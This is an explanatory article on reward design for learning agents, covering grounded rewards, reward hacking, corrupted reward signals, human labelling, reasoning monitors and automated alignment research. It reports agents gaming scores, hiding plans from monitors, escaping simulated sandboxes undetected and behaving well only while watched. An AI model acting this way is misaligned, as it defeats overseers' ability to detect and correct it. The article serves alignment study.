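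Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a judge can sometimes settle a dispute by doing the calculation. They expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect on questions that involve value judgements, which a judge can't settle by calculation.

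## Measured outcomes in the world as reward

Most work has no rulebook like that of chess, but much of it has measurable consequences. A language course can end in an exam, and a health plan can change a person's resting heart rate. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that AI agents should learn mainly from measurements like these.

Silver and Sutton object to human labels because an annotator usually judges an action before anyone sees what it does. If doctors reject unusual advice that would have worked, an agent trained on their verdicts will not learn to give it. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment, and list many possible signals, including exam results, profit, energy consumption and carbon dioxide levels. People can supply grounded rewards too. For example, someone who eats a cake can report that it was tasty, whereas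 an expert who grades the recipe is only predicting how the cake will turn out.

### Two levels of learning

No single measurement covers everything a user might ask for, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. It could be a neural network. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × (signal 1) + w₂ × (signal 2) + …

At the lower level, the policy learns to maximise this reward. At the upper level, occasional feedback from the user changes the weights.

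Suppose a user wants to get fitter, and the reward weights daily steps at 0.8 and sleep at 0.2. One plan raises steps by two units and cuts sleep by one, for a reward of 1.4. Another raises both by half a unit, for a reward of 0.5, so the policy learns to recommend the first. The user then reports feeling exhausted, and the weights change to 0.3 for steps and 0.7 for sleep. The first plan's reward falls to −0.1 while the second's stays at 0.5, so the policy switches to the second. In this way, a few complaints can redirect a policy that learns from thousands of measurements.

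Silver and Sutton think this would also make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward by trial and error. If an agent rewarded for making paperclips began to worry people, the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

### An assistant rewarded for exam results

One of their examples is a user who asks for help learning Spanish. The reward function returns the user's exam results, and the assistant learns which lessons, exercises and reminders lead to higher marks. The marks could also rise in ways that leave the user no better at Spanish:

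- The assistant drills the user on past papers and on essays to learn by heart.
- It drops speaking practice because the exam is written.
- It crams everything into the last week, and the user forgets most of it within a month.
- It steers the user towards an easier exam.
- It obtains the questions in advance, or feeds the user answers during the exam.
- It bribes or threatens the examiner, or alters the recorded mark.

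Even the mildest of these can have a large effect. Suppose an exam tests 100 words from a syllabus of 5,000, and 80 of them come from a group of 400 that appear often in past papers. A user who memorises only those 400 words scores 80% while knowing 8% of the syllabus. A user who knows a random half of the syllabus scores about 50%.

User feedback would catch some of these problems. A user who passes the exam and then can't order a meal in Madrid will complain, and the designers could add a conversation test to the reward function. But a user who never travels may stay happy with the mark. Which problems arise also depends on what the assistant can do. An agent with an email account and money might bribe someone, but a program that only sets exercises cannot.

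### Byrnes's objections

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) thinks the plan would fail for any sufficiently capable agent. His first objection is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. Adding human feedback to the reward does not remove the problem, because an agent could also pressure people into giving good ratings or suppress their signs of distress.

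Byrnes applies the same argument to the two-level scheme. If every possible set of weights rewards dangerous behaviour, no method of choosing the weights can produce a safe reward. The argument is convincing for an agent that can find and carry out extreme plans. For a weaker agent, many sets of weights may be harmless, and adjusting them could help. Byrnes also had to guess at the design, since Silver and Sutton describe it in only a few sentences.

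The next objection is that an agent may generalise wrongly from past rewards. Many reinforcement learning agents choose plans with a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. Because the estimate is fitted to past experience, it can be wrong about a new kind of plan. Byrnes compares this to people who, because of what they have learned, refuse to try an addictive drug that would strongly activate the brain's reward system. Some people with addictions take medicine that makes the drug less rewarding. That is good for them, but a programmer would not want an agent to edit its own reward function for similar reasons. If the agent acts on a mistaken estimate, the reward it receives will normally correct the estimate, but this happens too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer.

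Developers deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for years and produce profitable products, but it would stop working once an agent could plan well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. Such an agent might behave well while anyone was watching and act differently once nobody could stop it.

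Byrnes makes this prediction about agents that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning, but not about current language models, which get most of theirs from imitating human text.

### Could developers fix the reward in time?

One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that Silver might accept that the sketch is incomplete and say that researchers can improve it before agents become capable of irreversible harm. Byrnes replied that nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution. Another reader argued for restricting agents that may be misaligned, for example by resetting their memory, and using them for alignment research in the meantime. Byrnes thinks it unwise to depend on containing hostile agents that keep getting more capable.

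A stronger reply is that reward hacking also makes agents less useful. An agent that writes papers that look good but contain false results is a poor researcher, so companies may have to solve the problem before they can build very capable systems. Byrnes points out that an owner can withhold the reward until the result is certain, for instance until the money is in the bank. An agent that can learn from such rare rewards could become very profitable without caring about its owner, and the arrangement would last only until the agent could seize the reward for itself. The reader doubted that developers could safely give an agent so much freedom to earn money unless they had already solved much of the problem. Commercial pressure should at least remove the hacks that customers notice, but it gives companies less reason to look for the rest.

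A third reader thought Byrnes put too much weight on gaming and too little on generalisation. The reader argued that human feedback would punish early attempts to force good ratings, but the agent could still learn a goal that matches the feedback in training and not in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes replied that an agent that never stops learning will correct most such errors, except when an action is irreversible or when the agent deliberately avoids the situation that would correct it.

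A mathematical version of the worry comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, which the designers chose before the agent learned about its environment. For the average result to stay above a safety threshold, the reward must contain at least this much information about what the designers want:

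bits ≥ D / p

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The reward has to work like a long list of safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how demanding this is. If the threshold is 0.5 and an agent pursuing an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01, including the paper's allowance for variation, then D is 2.3 bits. The reward would need only about 290 kilobytes of information if *p* is one in a million, but about 290 gigabytes if *p* is one in a trillion. The proof also assumes that outcomes fall into groups whose values are unrelated. Learning that one outcome is good would then give no information about outcomes in other groups, but real reward models generalise more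 than that.

The theorem covers only a reward fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the reward while the agent acts could help, but leave open when that would be enough. The two-level scheme updates its reward, but Silver and Sutton note that one could also treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall objective. An agent built that way would still have the fixed goal of getting good feedback.

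### Slow, noisy and expensive outcomes

Real outcomes can provide poor feedback even when nobody games them. A Spanish exam might take place every six months and give one mark for 100 lessons, without showing which ones helped. To compare 16 responses, as GRPO did in training R1-Zero, an assistant teaching Spanish would need 16 learners and half a year.

Chance variation in outcomes makes this worse. Suppose learners' marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a better course would raise the average by 2. With 200 learners on each course, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 1 point, so the expected improvement is only twice the standard error. Detecting a 1-point improvement equally reliably would take 800 learners on each course. Every failed experiment also wastes someone's time, and in medicine it may injure a patient.

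Silver and Sutton see an advantage in slow feedback, such as the results of drug trials, because the delay may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. The brake is much weaker for clicks, sales and software errors, which an agent can measure within seconds. Developers who want fast progress therefore have a reason to reward whatever they can measure quickly, even if it matters less than outcomes that take longer to measure.

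Simulators are another way to get faster feedback. Silver and Sutton suggest using one to test the strength of new materials, although an agent can exploit a simulator's errors. Designers can also reward intermediate steps, such as weekly quizzes before an exam.

### Rewarding a means as an end

Rewarding intermediate steps can stop an agent from ever finishing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state environment. The agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1%, of reaching a halfway state with a reward of −1. There it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, say 20, and then returns it to the ordinary state.

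With these numbers, an agent that always heads for the goal earns about 0.19 per step. One that stops at the halfway state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the halfway state has a high *value*, meaning that someone who expects the agent to continue would expect a lot of reward to follow. Suppose the proxy is 90% true reward and 10% value, counting the ordinary state's value as zero:

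| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always head for the goal | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay halfway | −1 | 0.96 |

An agent trained on the proxy will stay halfway forever. In this example, so will an agent trained on any mixture with more than about 6% value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any share of value, however small, makes the proxy lead to the worst policy if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is small enough.

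Rewards learned from people can contain this mistake by accident. Someone comparing two clips of an agent will often prefer the one that ends closer to success. The standard method treats that preference as a sign that the clip itself earned more reward. If people compare single steps by their expected consequences, with enough data the method learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

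Their theorem applies only to the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and a valuable intermediate step is easy to repeat. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The agent was trained on a reward learned from human feedback, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

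They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI rewarded for each success could keep asking for only one minute, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end. The Spanish tutor would have the same incentive if each completed lesson earned a reward.

Designers can reward progress more safely with a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which Marklund and colleagues cite. It adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. In simple terms, the agent gains a bonus for moving closer to the goal and loses the same amount for moving away, so it earns nothing extra by going in circles or standing still. The method keeps the original goal intact, so it cannot help if that goal was already a proxy.

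For most people, many of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list, including profit, are means to other ends. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested language models with a written mandate to pursue a business objective. These models identified the same risks as models without the mandate, but found reasons to dismiss them and rated them less severe, even when the mandate warned that missing a real risk would be costly. The mandate was an instruction, not a training reward, so the experiment does not show what years of training on profit would do. It does suggest that a profit goal can distort a model's reports as well as its decisions, which would make the distortion harder for a supervisor to notice.

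### When the reward signal is corrupted

Even a well-chosen outcome has to reach the agent through a sensor, a form or a database. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes. For example, a household robot may discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. As with systematic grading errors, more data does not help, because the sensor gives the same false reading in the shower every time.

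If any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, the limit for a system that does not know its reward provably applies here too, so every policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy. Suppose a robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. In one world showers are worth 1 and cakes 0, and in another the values are swapped. The sensor's faults also differ, so that the readings are identical in both worlds. The robot must therefore behave the same way in both. If it spends a share *x* of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − *x* per step in the first world and *x* in the second, and one of these losses is always at least a half.

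Ordinary reinforcement learning can fail even under milder assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely, and that many states have high rewards. In some sets of environments that meet these conditions, the agent still does almost as badly as possible. With 100 unprotected states, it can lose 0.99 in reward per step out of a maximum of 1. An agent that treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward can do equally badly. Both agents observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so they have no other observations against which to check the reading in the shower.

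The way out is to let the agent learn about a state from somewhere else. A supervisor in another room could evaluate a recording of the robot in the shower, for example. Suppose at most *q* states give corrupt readings. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if it can observe each one in at least one of these ways:

- from a state that is known to be free of corruption
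- from more than 2q different states

If two states may be corrupt, five observations are enough, because at least three will be correct and agree. With this richer data, the average loss per step of an agent that aims for the true reward eventually falls to zero.

For the Spanish tutor, the nearest equivalent is having several people assess the learner separately. If at most one of three assessments can be corrupt, the majority will be right. But if all three use the same leaked questions, all three can be wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies. Everitt and colleagues designed their assumptions for faulty sensors and note that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions. Someone also has to justify the limit *q*, which the agent cannot work out from its readings alone.

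When no such data are available, they suggest optimising less hard. If two of 100 states with high readings are corrupt, an agent that picks one of the 100 at random has a 2% chance of choosing a corrupt one. An agent that always seeks the highest reading may choose a corrupt one every time.

The user feedback in Silver and Sutton's scheme can provide a second view of the agent's behaviour. It is most useful if the user gives it later, in a setting the agent cannot influence. A rating given while the assistant is flattering the user is as exposed to corruption as the sensor in the shower.

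### Building on the idea

David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build a system that teaches itself. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Without a game's rules to supply the reward, the company would have to choose what to reward.

Silver discussed that choice on a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes. Silver suggested that an agent whose overall goal was to support human well-being could notice people's distress and change what it was optimising. But Silver also said "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and expected that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

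In a talk, Sutton questioned whether people should worry so early about AI systems that "don't even exist yet." Byrnes replies that *Welcome to the Era of Experience* itself reasons at length about agents that don't exist yet. He asks its authors to write out their reward function in enough detail for others to look for flaws.

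## What small amounts of human checking add

Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on occasional user feedback to correct an otherwise automatic reward. People's time is expensive, so developers have to choose where such feedback would help most. They can ask people for correct answers to some training questions, collect comparisons to repair a flawed reward, or use human judgements only for testing.

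### Buying labels for selected questions

Majority-vote training collapses when wrong votes reinforce themselves. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *When Self-Belief Misleads* by using the correct answers to mask every question whose majority vote was wrong, so that it had no effect on the update. Training stayed stable with masking but collapsed without it. This shows that wrong votes cause the collapse, but masking them all is not a practical fix because it requires the correct answer to every question.

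The researchers then allowed themselves correct answers for only 20% of the questions. To measure how much a label is worth, they calculate the GRPO advantages twice, once from the vote and once from the correct answer. The distance between the two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences) is the "corrective advantage gap". It is zero when the vote is right. Suppose 4 of 8 responses share a wrong answer, which wins the vote:

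| Right responses among the other four | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.70 |
| 2 | 5.02 |
| 3 | 5.33 |

A human label helps most when the correct answer narrowly loses the majority vote, because training on the vote would then penalize many correct responses. If no response is correct, the correct label gives them all a reward of 0. This prevents a harmful update but provides no learning signal, and dropping the question would have the same effect without needing a label.

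Nobody can calculate the gap before buying the label, so the method, called CARE, predicts it. Two small classifiers learn from the labels bought so far. They look at how the answers divide, how long the responses are and the model's internal activations. With the settings for the larger models, a batch of 64 questions is handled as follows:

1. The first classifier estimates how likely each vote is to be right. The 16 most reliable questions keep their votes, and the less certain a vote is, the smaller its update.
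2. The second classifier estimates the gap for the other questions. The 13 or so with the largest estimates get correct answers.
3. Training ignores the remaining 35.

The table gives average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Model | Votes only | Votes plus 20% random labels | CARE, 20% labels | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
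| Qwen3-4B | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Labelling a random 20% of questions made little difference, and those runs still collapsed, because training still used the votes on the other 80%, including the wrong ones. When the researchers discarded those votes and trained only on the labelled questions, the models did better. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from ignoring doubtful votes. Choosing carefully which questions to label also helped, since replacing the second classifier with a random choice lowered the scores.

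On logic puzzles, the smallest model scored 21.0% using a fifth of the labels and no votes, compared with 20.9% using all the labels and 3.6% using votes alone.

The labels came from an existing answer key, so the experiment did not test how well people could supply them. Labeling a fifth of the 17,398 questions in each of two passes through the data would also take up to about 7,000 labels. The researchers manually set the share of votes to keep for each model, which would be hard to do without correct answers.

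### Repairing a reward with comparisons

For many tasks there is no correct answer to buy, but people can say which of two attempts is better. The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose starts from a reward that someone has written and learns a correction to add to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy *k* times and a reference policy *k* times, and ask people to compare all k² pairs of runs.
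3. Fit the correction to all the comparisons so far, and repeat.

When a comparison contradicts the written reward, either the reward underrated the better run or it overrated the worse one. The method assumes the second, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too generous. It fits the correction by minimising

preference loss + λ₁ × (corrections to both runs, where the written reward agreed)² + λ₂ × (corrections to the better run, where it disagreed)²

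The first term makes the repaired reward fit the comparisons. The other two discourage unnecessary changes, and their weights shrink as evidence accumulates.

Suppose a robot can follow four plans, and the reference policy always follows plan C:

| Plan | Written reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 8 |

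The robot starts with A. People prefer C to A, so the correction lowers A's reward below 4, and the robot switches to D. In the first case, D is the best plan, and the robot has found it after one comparison. In the second case, people prefer D to C, which agrees with the written reward, so there is no further correction and the robot never tries B.

#### The regret bound

A variant of the method avoids getting stuck by sometimes comparing other policies. It does so when the usual pair would reveal much less than the most informative pair of policies that could still be optimal. Regret is the total amount by which the compared policies fall short of the best one over *T* rounds. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order of

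C₁ (κ√λ W + κ√d + BW√d) √(Td)

Here *d* is the number of features that describe a run, B and W limit the size of the features and their weights, and λ is a regularisation constant. C₁ controls how readily the method keeps the usual pair. The bound grows with √T, so running four times as many rounds halves the average shortfall it allows per round.

The constant κ can make the bound very loose, because it rises from about 9.5 when BW is 2 to about 22,000 when BW is 10. If one run is so much better that people always choose it, their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

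The proof assumes that a run's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It also assumes that people comparing two runs choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)), where D is the first run's true reward minus the second's. This version applies when the effects of every action are known, and a second version adds terms for learning them.

The regret bound does not cover the method used in the experiments, which is simpler and omits the extra comparisons. For that method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The guarantee requires error-free comparisons of every run that either policy can produce, and a repaired reward that fits all of those comparisons.

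#### Results with simulated people

The researchers tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the tomato-watering game. It beat the reference policy in all four, and after the first round no rival method outperformed it. In the tomato game, one rival learned a reward function from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, that function still rewarded the agent for being next to a tomato, so the agent stayed beside one and left the others dry.

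Each round used many comparisons, with 361 in the simplest settings and 6,241 in the pandemic simulation. At a minute each, the 6,241 comparisons would take one person about 104 hours. A program with access to the true reward made all the comparisons. In the insulin setting, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repaired reward was still an imperfect proxy for the true one.

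### Tests kept out of training

Checking a finished policy can take far fewer judgements. If people examine 300 randomly chosen responses and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. This holds no matter how the policy was trained, even if its reward was bad. But the result applies only to that policy and to the kinds of questions in the sample.

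The guarantee weakens if developers use the test to choose what to release. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with an error rate of 1%, tests each on 300 new responses and releases the first that passes. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Rewarding the policy for each verdict would weaken the guarantee much more, because training would then make every mistake that the checkers overlook more common.

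A stopping rule uses a test more sparingly. The developer periodically measures accuracy on held-out questions and stops training when accuracy falls. Choosing among 20 saved versions of the model uses at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20) of information from the test, so training has little opportunity to exploit the test's flaws. A test of 500 questions would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points at 70% accuracy, so it would reveal a collapse quickly but could miss a slow decline.

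Such tests can expose problems that don't show up in the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only the labels the rule predicted. Some models learned to list the labels without finding a rule. From about step 250, the training reward kept rising while the true reward stalled. In another study they cite, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's responses. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it detects only gains that depend on wording.

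### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

People cannot read everything a policy writes, but a monitor can select what they should look at. The monitor is often another language model, which reads the policy's actions and the reasoning the policy writes before acting. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

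Suppose a policy cheats on a test in 100 responses. In 90 of them the reasoning mentions the plan to cheat, so a monitor that reads the reasoning catches them. It misses the other 10. If the developer penalises every flagged response, training removes the 90, but the other 10 still earn full reward and can become more common. The monitor then catches none of the cheating instead of 90%, and because it raises no warnings, the training appears to have worked. The developer could instead read the flagged responses, find the weakness in the test and fix it. The 10 unflagged responses would then lose their reward too, and leaving the plan out of the reasoning would bring no advantage.

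Monitors may become less useful even if nobody trains against them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reports some of the institute's figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Models that need to write down less of their working leave less for a monitor to read.

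In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

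Ordinary training may be part of the cause. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. Training without human labels typically uses both. A model with more control won't necessarily use it to hide anything, and AISI explicitly told models to leave something out when it tested this ability.

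### Automated researchers steered by a score

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied what happens when an automatic score directs a whole research project. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five benchmarks. The score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero.

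The researchers expected cheating and designed the project to resist it. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor had to approve their code before each training run. The researchers also hid another benchmark from the agents. Once they had used that benchmark to choose methods for further testing, they no longer treated it as an independent test of those methods. They relied instead on an audit in which another model invented new scenarios, and they did not use its results to select anything.

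Of the 1,601 methods, the researchers identified 39 (2.4%) as cheating, some in more than one way:

- In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In 10 cases, an agent made training data that copied a benchmark's format.
- In 8 cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

Only one of these methods, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its task, and none became a reported result.

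The best methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours and in almost all the audits. Gains from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over, which supports using several. But the 2.4% figure may understate the cheating. Detection relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and the model that confirmed each case had also done the research, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more reward-seeking researcher might tamper with the scoring.

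The checks on general ability had too few questions to catch any but large drops in score. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because with 200 questions a method could fail the check only if its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The fact that all ten scores fell suggests that the loss is real, although no single test was large enough to establish it.

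People still chose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. This is far less work than scoring 1,601 methods, but everything the agents optimised depended on it.

### What people have to get right

Each of these methods assumes something about the human checkers. CARE collects human labels for questions on which the model's vote is probably wrong. These questions are likely to be harder than average, so people may also make more mistakes on them. Developers could collect labels for easier questions instead, but would then have to assume that what the model learns carries over to the harder ones.

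Reward repair assumes a particular link between what people value and what they choose. That link can fail when people compare short clips, as with the agent that stayed on its ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore used mostly whole runs, where they expected the problem to matter less, but whole runs make it harder to tell which step was at fault.

A held-out test depends least on such assumptions, but its judges must be able to recognise errors. If they miss a fifth of errors at random, finding none in 300 responses still shows that the true error rate is below 1.25%. But no number of responses will reveal a kind of error that all the judges miss, such as a subtle flaw in a persuasive proof.
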